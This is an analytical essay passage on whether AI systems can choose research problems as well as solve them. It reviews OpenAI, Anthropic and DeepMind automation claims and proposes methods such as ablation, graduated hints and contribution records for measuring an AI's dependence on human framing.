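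We also tend to judge people's intelligence separately from whether they choose their own problems. A research assistant whose professor assigns every task doesn't become more intelligent when the professor retires and the assistant has to choose the tasks. A mathematician who stops looking for new problems at seventy may still be able to solve them. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we can work out by reason how to get what we want, but can't decide by reason alone what to want. If he was right, a system with no aims of its own lacks something other than the ability to reason.

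Will Conner, a Daily Nous reader, suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively, and complained that the comment hardly argues against this. Daniel Story, another reader, made the more damaging objection that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but then calls it anthropocentric to require motor control, which humans use in some cognitive tasks.

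Story's objection applies at least as well to choosing problems. People put a lot of thought into which problems to take up, so this thinking counts as a task under the comment's own definition. The word "almost" allows a system to fail at a few tasks, but choosing problems is hard to count among them because scientists, managers and governments all do it constantly.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus count autonomous goal-directed behaviour among the original standards for AGI. They object that language models lack persistent goals and rely on people to formulate tasks, evaluate the results and correct mistakes. They cite Legg and Hutter for the original standard, but Legg and Hutter's agent receives its reward from outside and never decides what is worth pursuing, so the citation doesn't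 support their objection. The reliance on people is a better argument, but it doesn't show whether the models can't formulate tasks or simply aren't asked to.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) rejects the question. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer is "yes" in one sense and "no" in another. That seems right about the phrase "human-level intelligence", but we can still ask which of those abilities a particular system has.

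The comparison with the oracle also leaves out the fact that people can ask an oracle what to work on. An oracle that answered "Which of these twenty questions should we study first?" badly would lack a skill, even though it had waited to be asked. Judging problems well and starting work unprompted are therefore separate, and a system can do either without the other.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* takes two senses of autonomy from philosophy. One is freedom from external constraints, and the other is the capacity to pursue goals without assistance. A system lacks that freedom if it must wait for permission, and it lacks some of that capacity if it picks hopeless problems whenever nobody advises it. *Defining AI Agents* lists the ability to form objectives under goal-directed behaviour and treats autonomy as a separate dimension.

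### Ends and subproblems

Suppose a city council wants fewer children to have asthma attacks. This is a choice of ends, and no calculation would have proved the council wrong if it had spent the money on libraries instead. Somebody then has to decide what to study, and some of those choices are plainly better than others.

A simple way to compare possible studies is to calculate

p × g / c,

where p is the chance that the study succeeds, g is how much success would contribute to the end, and c is the cost. Here are some invented figures:

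| Question | Chance of success | Attacks prevented a year if it succeeds | Months of work | Expected attacks prevented, per month of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which classrooms have mould? | 0.9 | 200 | 3 | 60 |
| Would moving lorries away from schools help? | 0.5 | 900 | 6 | 75 |
| Can we develop a new drug? | 0.01 | 20,000 | 60 | 3.3 |

The study of lorries comes out best. If the council insisted on results within four months, only the study of mould would finish in time, so a change in what the council wants can change the right answer without anybody becoming more or less intelligent. But if an adviser put the drug's chance of success at 50%, the last column would give 167 for the drug, and the council would spend five years on a project that will almost certainly fail. The adviser would have made a mistake about the world, which Hume's argument doesn't excuse.

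Choosing a useful subproblem for a given end is therefore a cognitive task like any other. A system could do it on request, without needing goals of its own, and people could check the result. Conner's "new goals" may include such subproblems, in which case he is right to require them. If he means new ultimate ends, the oracle is a good counterexample to his requirement.

The distinction is less clear when the goal is vague. Someone who sets out to "advance number theory" has barely specified what would count as an advance, so their choice of subproblems largely determines what the goal is. Choosing well then takes taste as well as accurate estimates, and experts disagree about taste.

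The best-known study of how people find problems comes from art, which is an extreme case. The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi showed art students a table of objects and asked each student to choose some, arrange them and draw the result (*The Creative Vision*, 1976). The students who explored the objects more thoroughly before settling on an arrangement tended to produce drawings that judges considered more original, and to be more successful as artists some years later.

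The study supports the view that finding a problem matters to the quality of the work. But the same student chose the objects and drew them, so a student who was more interested in art might have done both with more care. To separate the two skills, the researchers could have asked some students to draw arrangements that others had made. AI research has the opposite difficulty, because people usually choose the problem and the model solves it, so the results are mostly about solving.

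### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. By this definition, the milestone concerns work on problems that somebody else has selected.

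OpenAI tried to measure what kinds of work its agents do, using a list of research tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. The list divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI classified the agents' output and measured the amount of text in each category. The amount grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total.

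This measure is a poor guide to ability. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while its code may run to thousands of lines, so planning would make up little of the text even if agents did all of it. The share also depends on what researchers ask for. If they prefer to plan for themselves, the agents will write few plans, however well they can plan.

OpenAI also measured how often people had to step in. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier made these judgements, and the figures leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. They show that the agents needed help on long tasks, but an intervention might supply a password, correct a bug or change the whole direction of the work, and only the last of these has much to do with choosing which problem to solve.

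OpenAI also says that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that this figure adds up the agents' running time and does not compare their work with what people would get done.

Such figures can change when a company changes what it permits, even if its models stay the same. On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class work in the training runs that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. An outsider who judged Astra by how much research it was involved in would have wrongly concluded that it had become less able.

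OpenAI's next target is an automated researcher that should be able to generate research questions, which it hopes to have by March 2028, according to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, which relays a report in Fortune. Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected automation to happen in roughly this order, as they considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

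### Anthropic's automation index

Later in September, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The figure comes from a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and the Associated Press report in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* describe these four levels:

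| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | Large chunks of the work, under close human direction |
| AL4 ("leads") | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt and under human supervision |
| AL5 (fully autonomous) | Identifies a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it |

By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, while Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* gives a starting figure of 1% for March. Both starting figures imply a steep rise.

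IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic calculated the 26% figure. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the automation levels. Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, and an outside check would make the figure much more convincing.

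Even a perfectly accurate figure would barely measure problem selection. A task reaches AL4 when somebody writes a high-level prompt and Claude does most of the rest, so that person has already named the problem. Claude may still have to do a good deal of framing, but it doesn't have to notice that the problem exists or decide that it deserves attention. If choosing problems made up 5% of the work, Claude could lead the other 95% without ever choosing a problem.

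AL5 includes identifying the problem, but it also requires deploying the solution without human involvement. If a careful company insisted that a person approve every deployment, none of its work would reach AL5, even if its model chose problems better than anyone on the staff. The absence of AL5 work at Anthropic could therefore reflect a model's poor judgement about which problems to solve, a sensible rule about deployment, or both.

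### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provides more direct evidence about judgement. It describes how the company's employees progress from tasks that others specify ("The export button isn't working, please fix it") to goals for which they design the approach, and finally to deciding which problems the team should work on. Anthropic says that Claude still has large gaps in its judgement when choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

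To measure part of this judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and the later Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

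The test uses only moments at which the researcher chose badly, so the 64% does not show that the models have better judgement than a human. Anthropic acknowledges this. When it checked 127 other moments at which the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

The two results allow a rough calculation. Let q be the share of all moments at which researchers choose badly, and suppose that the figure of 20% applies to Mythos Preview. Its overall share of wins would be

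0.64q + 0.20(1 − q),

which is more than half only if q is above 0.68. The model would have the better judgement overall only if researchers went wrong at more than two-thirds of such moments, which seems unlikely of people whom Anthropic pays to do research. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models faced the same moments, although a judge from the same family of models may favour the kind of answer that newer versions give.

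This test does measure selection, but only of subproblems. The researcher had already decided to find out why the run was crashing, and the model had to choose what to look at next.

In an earlier project that gave agents more freedom, Anthropic set several Claude agents to work on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for roughly $18,000 in computing, though the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

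So the agents could find productive subproblems when they had a score to improve. This is a considerable achievement, but it is a weaker test of judgement than it looks, because they could see from the score which hypotheses had been worth trying. A scientist choosing a topic for the next five years has no such score.

### Questions that people supplied

Results have been less impressive on tasks without a ready-made score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The researchers who had written those papers rejected both results. Since people supplied the questions, this is evidence about how well agents carry out research and perhaps how well they choose subproblems. It doesn't show how they would have done with questions of their own.

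Somebody posed each mathematical problem used to test an AI system, and often somebody else picked it for the test. The results can still look like independent discoveries, especially if the problem had been open for decades. People chose the open problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set (September 2026), and AI systems in the First Proof exercise received exact questions to answer. Success in either can be strong evidence of solving ability, but neither tests whether a system can find a good question.

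Quattrociocchi and colleagues note that some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős are open because they are obscure rather than deep. A mathematician who could tell the obscure problems from the deep ones would save years of work. A machine may not need this skill, because it can attempt every problem on the list and keep whatever it solves. In terms of the asthma example, errors in estimating p hardly matter when c is small enough.

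Attempts that take little compute don't help with g, the value of an answer. A proof checker accepts any correct proof, however pointless the theorem. The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 are therefore evidence of selection only to the extent that the model, not OpenAI's staff, picked the problems. Even then, we would need to know which problems it passed over, since a system that writes up everything it can prove has not selected anything.

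### How much the choice matters

Anthropic considers the objection that people still do the part of research that matters most. It replies that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which is work Claude is good at. If that is right, a company could automate most of AI research while people still choose most of the problems.

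The reply is plausible as a claim about speed, but there is a limit to it. If choosing problems takes a share s of the work and everything else becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

With s at 5% and k at 10, the factor is about 6.9. Even if everything else took no time, the factor could not exceed 20. Anthropic reports that its employees now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. When experiments take less time, people have more of them to choose from, so choosing takes up more of their time and matters more.

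Anthropic adds that "research taste" may be just another ability that AI systems lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. The improvement in the next-step test is some evidence for this prediction, though only for small decisions within an investigation. If the prediction is correct, it also counts against the first position, because systems would have had to acquire the ability, not merely be given permission.

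### Separating poor judgement from lack of permission

An experiment could tell the two apart if it fixed the end in advance and varied only what the system was allowed to do. It might go like this:

1. A panel states an end and collects 40 research questions that might serve it. Each is small enough to attempt in a few weeks, and nobody knows the answers.
2. In the first condition, the system only recommends five questions. It needs no permission to act, since people will do the work.
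3. In the second condition, the system may choose any five questions and work on them within a budget.
4. In the third condition, the system receives the end, the list and the tools, but no instruction to choose or begin.
5. Experienced researchers recommend five questions from the same information.
6. Separate teams attempt all 40 questions, including those that nobody recommended, and judges rate the value of each result without knowing who recommended it.

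The sixth step is expensive but necessary. If the teams attempted only the recommended questions, we couldn't tell whether the system had rejected a better one. The step also separates choosing questions from solving them, because the same teams do the work no matter who chose the question.

The judges could then calculate a selection score,

(V − R) / (B − R),

where V is the total value of the five chosen questions, R is the average total for five questions picked at random, and B is the total for the best five. If R is 10 and B is 30, a system whose choices are worth 16 scores 0.3, and researchers whose choices are worth 22 score 0.6.

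A system that scored near zero in the first condition would have poor judgement, since nothing prevented it from giving good advice. One that scored well in the first two conditions but did nothing in the third would have good judgement but no initiative, perhaps because its developers had trained it to wait for instructions. This system could still be fully general on the view in the Nature comment. A system that recommended good questions but worked on worse ones when free to choose might have a different aim, or might have difficulty acting on its own advice.

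The panel could also test whether the system can find questions, not just rank them, by asking it for ten of its own and mixing them with ten from researchers before the teams begin. This would be harder than ranking, because a list of candidates already excludes most bad ideas.

The judges' ratings would be the weakest part. The value of a result may take decades to become clear, and a panel might prefer questions that resemble its own work. Using old questions would avoid the wait, since historians already know which ones led to valuable results, but a model's web training data may include that information too.

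## How to measure dependence on human framing

An experiment on choosing research questions isolates one kind of human help, but most systems get several kinds at once. The table applies the three views of generality to six cases. The middle three use the same language model and differ only in the software around it.

| Case | Range of tasks | Skill after subtracting preparation | Doing the whole job, including the framing |
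|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Very low: it does only arithmetic | None: engineers built in every method, and it learns nothing | None: a person has to turn the situation into a sum |
| AlphaZero | Low: it plays three board games, with a separate trained copy for each | Low: it found good moves by itself, but only after millions of practice games that people had set up | Very low: people supplied the board, the moves and the definition of a win |
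| Language model in a minimal interface | High: it can work in most fields that use text | Uncertain: it solves some games that are new to it, but outsiders don't know what its training covered | Moderate: it can work out the rules and goal of a game, but somebody chose the game |
| The same model in a handmade harness | Highest of the three versions, on tasks that suit the harness | Lower than in the minimal interface if the harness contains strategy, about the same if it contains only general memory | Lower if people put their own framing of the tasks into the harness |
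| The same model in a harness it wrote | Between the other two versions, on the games tested so far | Higher than with handmade strategy, because people contributed less to the score | Higher than with handmade strategy: the model chose what to represent and remember, but people defined success |
| Schooled adult | High: it includes physical and social tasks as well as intellectual ones | High: adults learn many new tasks in a few attempts, and their schooling rarely targeted the test | Highest: adults notice and frame everyday problems, though often with some help |

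On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 scored far higher in a harness that people had developed than in the ones it wrote, so the handmade harness ranks higher on range alone. The self-written harness may rank higher on the other two definitions if the handmade one contains strategy for those games. The adult and the language model are hard to rank by range because each can do many things that the other can't, but the adult ranks higher on doing the whole job. The calculator can also move up the ranking, because it contributes to far more tasks than AlphaZero does, although it completes almost none of them.

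Several of these verdicts contain an "if", because they depend on how much the help contributed. Researchers have four ways to find out.

### Withdrawing inputs one at a time

The most direct method is an ablation study. A tester runs the complete system on a set of tasks, then removes one human input and runs the system again, restoring that input before removing the next. The drop in the score shows how much the system relied on the missing input.

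In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested how much the procedure built around a model contributed to the results of Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for research mathematics. In Aletheia, a generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for mistakes and a reviser corrects them, and this cycle repeats until the verifier approves or the attempts run out. The researchers gave the same prompts to Gemini Deep Think, which used the same underlying model without the cycle. Deep Think solved eight of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved, using about twice as much computing per problem as Aletheia.

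The experiment shows that the model could solve most of these problems without help from the people who designed the cycle. However, the 13 problems were on the list because Aletheia had solved them, so Deep Think could at best match it. Aletheia had attempted 700 problems, and Deep Think might have solved some of the other 687. A fair comparison would run both systems on all 700.

The main weakness of the method is that inputs interact. Here are invented results for two systems that each receive a tailored prompt and some worked examples:

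| Inputs present | Tasks solved by system X | Tasks solved by system Y |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and examples | 80 | 80 |
| Examples only | 78 | 30 |
| Prompt only | 77 | 30 |
| Neither | 30 | 30 |

X loses 50 tasks without both the prompt and the examples, but only 2 without the prompt and 3 without the examples, because either input can substitute for the other. Removing one input at a time therefore makes X look almost independent of human framing. Y loses 50 tasks when either input is removed. Adding those two losses gives 100, more than the 80 tasks Y solved.

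A common remedy, the Shapley value, averages the loss from each input over every order of removal. X loses 2 tasks if the prompt is removed first and 47 if it is removed second, an average of 24.5. The average for the examples is 25.5, and for Y it is 25 for each input. Each system's averages add up to 50, but they make the two systems look nearly identical, even though X solves almost as many tasks with either input alone as with both, while Y needs both. Reporting the whole table is better, although ten inputs would require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows.

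Testers also can't remove all of the human framing. To remove part of the training text, they would have to train a new model, and without a statement of the problem, the model would have nothing to solve.

### Counting hints

The opposite approach starts with no help and adds it gradually. Psychologists have long done this with children in dynamic assessment. Help from the examiner would invalidate an ordinary test, but in dynamic assessment the examiner helps on purpose and records either how much the child improves or how much help the child needs.

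Graduated prompts, which Campione and Brown describe in *Dynamic assessment* (1985), are a standard way of counting help. The procedure has four steps:

1. The tester writes a fixed series of hints, from a vague suggestion to explicit instructions.
2. The child attempts a problem and gets the next hint only after failing.
3. The child works through similar problems until able to solve them alone.
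4. The tester changes the form of the problems but keeps the underlying principle, and counts the hints again.

Two children who fail a problem get the same mark on an ordinary test, even if one needed only a nudge and the other needed the entire method. Counting the hints each child needs shows this difference. In 1983, Bryant, Brown and Campione compared how well hint counts and ordinary ability tests predicted children's improvement between a first and a final test. The hint-based score had a correlation of about 0.60 with improvement, and the ability score had one of 0.38, so they accounted for about 36% and 14% of the variation in improvement, respectively. Hint counts, particularly those from problems in a new form, still improved the prediction after the researchers had allowed for ability scores. Part of this advantage may arise because the hints and the final test concerned the same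 kind of puzzle.

The procedure transfers easily to AI systems. For a puzzle like the mutilated checkerboard, the hints might be:

1. Look for something that every domino has in common.
2. Colour the squares alternately.
3. Count the squares of each colour.
4. Compare the two counts with what 31 dominoes would need.

A real test would need an unpublished puzzle, because models have been trained on text about this one. The tester should also report the number of hints needed for each puzzle, not just the average. If one system needs two hints on each of ten puzzles, and another solves five alone but needs all four hints on the rest, both average two. The average doesn't show that only the second system can solve some puzzles without any framing.

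The hints also differ greatly in how much they reveal, and "Colour the squares alternately" contains nearly the whole solution. In principle, a tester could measure hints in bits. A hint that picks one approach out of 1,024 equally likely ones supplies log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and a hint that rules out half of them supplies one bit. But this requires a list of possible approaches, and a problem is often hard because nobody has such a list. The person who writes the hints also has one solution in mind, so the hints may be useless to a system that tries a different approach.

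Every hint also gives the system another attempt. A system with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt will solve 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of problems within five attempts, even if the four hints don't help. The tester therefore needs a second set of runs that replaces each hint with "try again".

According to the abstract of *Can we get better assessment from a tutoring system*, dynamic assessment takes longer than ordinary test questions. *Dynamic Testing of Instructional Needs* (2025) explores a version for schools that keeps only the training stage. AI systems can make the attempts quickly, but people still have to write good hints for every new problem.

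### Recording who did which part

Researchers can also watch a project as it normally happens and record who did each part of the thinking. This is the idea behind vertical generality. The tester lists the steps before work starts, notes who completed each one, and adds up the system's share. An invented mathematics paper might give this record:

| Step | Hours an expert would need | Who did it |
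|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | 5 | Person |
| Reduce it to a simpler question | 20 | Person |
| Prove the key lemma | 10 | AI |
| Write out the details | 100 | AI |
| Check the proof | 15 | Person |

The AI system did two of the five steps, or 40%. Weighted by hours, its share is 110/150, or 73%. Neither figure measures how far the system would have got alone, because nobody would have looked for the lemma without the reduction. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) argue against percentages because steps depend on each other in this way. They add that weighting by time, length, originality or importance would give different splits, and that a short lemma can remove the main obstacle to a theorem.

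Mathematicians and AI companies have therefore proposed scales with descriptions in place of percentages. Feng and colleagues' proposal has three levels of autonomy:

| Level | Who supplied the mathematics |
|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People supplied the core, and the AI system's part was minor |
| C, collaboration | People and the AI system both contributed something essential |
| A, essentially autonomous | The AI system supplied the core without essential human intervention |

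A separate number rates the result's significance. Level 0 has negligible novelty, like a contest problem, and level 1 is new but falls short of a research paper. Level 2 is publishable in a reputable journal, level 3 is a major advance of the kind that the top five general journals publish, and level 4 is a landmark for a generation. The separate scale is useful because autonomy doesn't measure difficulty. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude".

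Feng and colleagues give a C2 rating to one of their papers, for which Aletheia proposed the overall strategy and the mathematicians worked out the proof, the reverse of the usual division of labour. They give an A2 rating to another paper, which calculates quantities called eigenweights. They also propose "interaction cards" that list what people asked and what the system returned. The card for the eigenweights paper shows three human requests, one for each of three families of mathematical groups, and a correct solution to each.

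A result can be rated "essentially autonomous" even though people posed every question. The rating is reasonable for the solution, but it leaves out problem selection and most of the framing. Tian and Narayanan rate the framing separately. They use F-0 when people give the system a specific target, F-1 when the system proposes a subproblem or reformulation that materially changes the direction, and F-2 when it finds the question itself and explains why the question is new and important. Other scales cover how people and the system worked together, who checked the result and who wrote the explanation.

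Tian and Narayanan applied these scales to 24 recent results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. All 24 got F-0. One result approximated the capacity of a channel that randomly deletes bits. AI agents developed the arguments, ran the checks and drafted the manuscript, while the human author posed the question, steered the work and later wrote that he didn't fully understand the proof. The agents did nearly all the steps but still got F-0 for framing. The sample is limited because Tian and Narayanan chose illustrative cases and relied on what authors disclosed, and many of the results settle conjectures that people had already published.

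On some scales, even the highest level includes human framing. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), the top level is "AI as Research Associate", where a person still provides the idea, outlines the plan and periodically reviews the work. By contrast, *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open language model for mathematics and search, reserves its top level, L5, for AI that also identifies research objectives. The model's developers rated their own use of AI between L2 and L4, with more autonomy in operational tasks than in design. They concluded that a single level for the whole workflow would be misleading.

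A detailed record of contributions avoids the need to assign levels. *Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026), a mathematics paper written with the help of an AI system called Co-Scientist, has a table of who contributed what to each component. The system produced formal versions of the central definition, but the mathematician had selected the object and connected it to earlier work. For one set of results, the system suggested directions, and the mathematician supplied or substantially repaired the arguments. Readers can see from the table who did the framing, provided the person who kept the record remembered accurately and credited both sides fairly.

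A record of who did what can't settle who deserves credit. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) observes that a sceptic can credit every joint discovery to people using AI as a tool. The record also shows only what the system did, and the system may have been able to do more.

### Repeating the help on held-out tasks

To apply the recurrence test, a tester has to find out which help people must repeat for new tasks. The tester lets people prepare a prompt or harness on one set of tasks, freezes it, and runs the system with and without it on held-out tasks. People then prepare the system again for the held-out tasks. If the score is then much higher than with the frozen version, the original help did not carry over to the new tasks.

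In this invented example, engineers spend 40 hours on each round of preparation:

| Average score | Harness P | Harness Q |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets of tasks, no harness | 20 | 20 |
| Development tasks, with the harness | 70 | 70 |
| Held-out tasks, with the same harness | 65 | 25 |
| Held-out tasks, after 40 more hours of work | 70 | 70 |

Harnesses P and Q both add 50 points on the development tasks. On the held-out tasks, P still adds 45 points, or 90% of that gain, so most of its help is needed only once. Q adds only five points, or 10%, so its engineers must do nearly all the work again. The same comparison works when the developer is a model, as in Lehmann and Vahdati's study.

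The result depends on which tasks the tester holds out. If the held-out tasks closely resemble the development tasks, a narrow harness will pass, and if they are very different, almost any help will fail. The tester should therefore use several sets of held-out tasks, each less like the development tasks than the last, and report where the benefit disappears.

Small differences are also hard to detect. Lehmann and Vahdati calculate that their experiment, even with 27 runs, could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more. Their average gain was smaller than that, and results varied widely between games. Scores rose on 13 held-out games and fell on seven. The largest average gain on a game was 20.44 points, and the largest loss was 15.03.

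Held-out tasks also get used up, because they become development tasks once engineers have prepared for them. Feng and colleagues point out that a research problem is effectively "single use", because later systems can find a published solution on the internet.

### A reporting profile

Each method misses something that another can detect, so evaluators could report several results together. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, provides a precedent. It codes systems separately for who selects the problem, who judges the evidence, whether the system runs experiments without approval for each step, whether it revises its hypotheses, and whether the developers disclose their prompts and interventions.

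The profile below combines the methods described in this section, and no organisation has adopted it as a standard. The last column shows the profile for Aletheia's attempt at the Erdős problems, based on Feng and colleagues' account.

| Entry | What to report | Aletheia on the Erdős problems |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | The collection of tasks and how the tester chose it | 700 problems marked as open in one database, all in mathematics |
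| Performance | Results on every task attempted, including failures | 212 possible solutions; of the 200 that people could mark, 63 were technically correct and 13 answered the intended question |
| Help by stage | Who did the development, selection, framing, solving and checking | People built the system, chose the database, supplied the statements and checked the answers; Aletheia wrote the solutions |
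| Recurrence | Which help people must repeat, and for what | The design serves every problem; people must check each new set of answers |
| System boundary | What produced the score, including tools and people | The November 2025 Gemini model, the cycle of generator, verifier and reviser, and web tools; the human checkers are outside |

The performance entry shows a failure of framing that a count of correct proofs would miss. Fifty of the 63 technically correct solutions used a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often one that made it trivial. Aletheia had received a written statement of each problem, but mathematicians still had to recognise that these solutions answered the wrong questions.

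The result depends just as much on whether the people who check the solutions count as part of the system. Someone who picked one of the 200 marked solutions at random would have had a 6.5% chance of getting a correct answer to the intended question. If they had received only the 13 solutions that passed the checking, they would have got a correct answer every time, but from a system that included a team of mathematicians. Feng and colleagues give their novel Erdős solutions an A for autonomy because people corrected only minor inaccuracies in them. That grade reflects how each solution was produced, but not the work of finding the few good ones among 212.

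The entry for recurrence is the least certain, because one set of problems can't show whether a new field would need new help. Aletheia's later attempt at First Proof, a set of ten research problems, provides a little more evidence. Aletheia used newer Gemini models and received the problem statements exactly as published. Over two runs, it produced solutions to six of the problems, and most of the experts consulted judged those solutions correct. Nobody had to tailor a prompt to each problem, but all ten were in mathematics.

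Many profiles would have gaps, which evaluators should leave visible. For 11 of their 24 results, Tian and Narayanan could not tell from the public accounts how people and the AI system had worked together, so they entered a dash.
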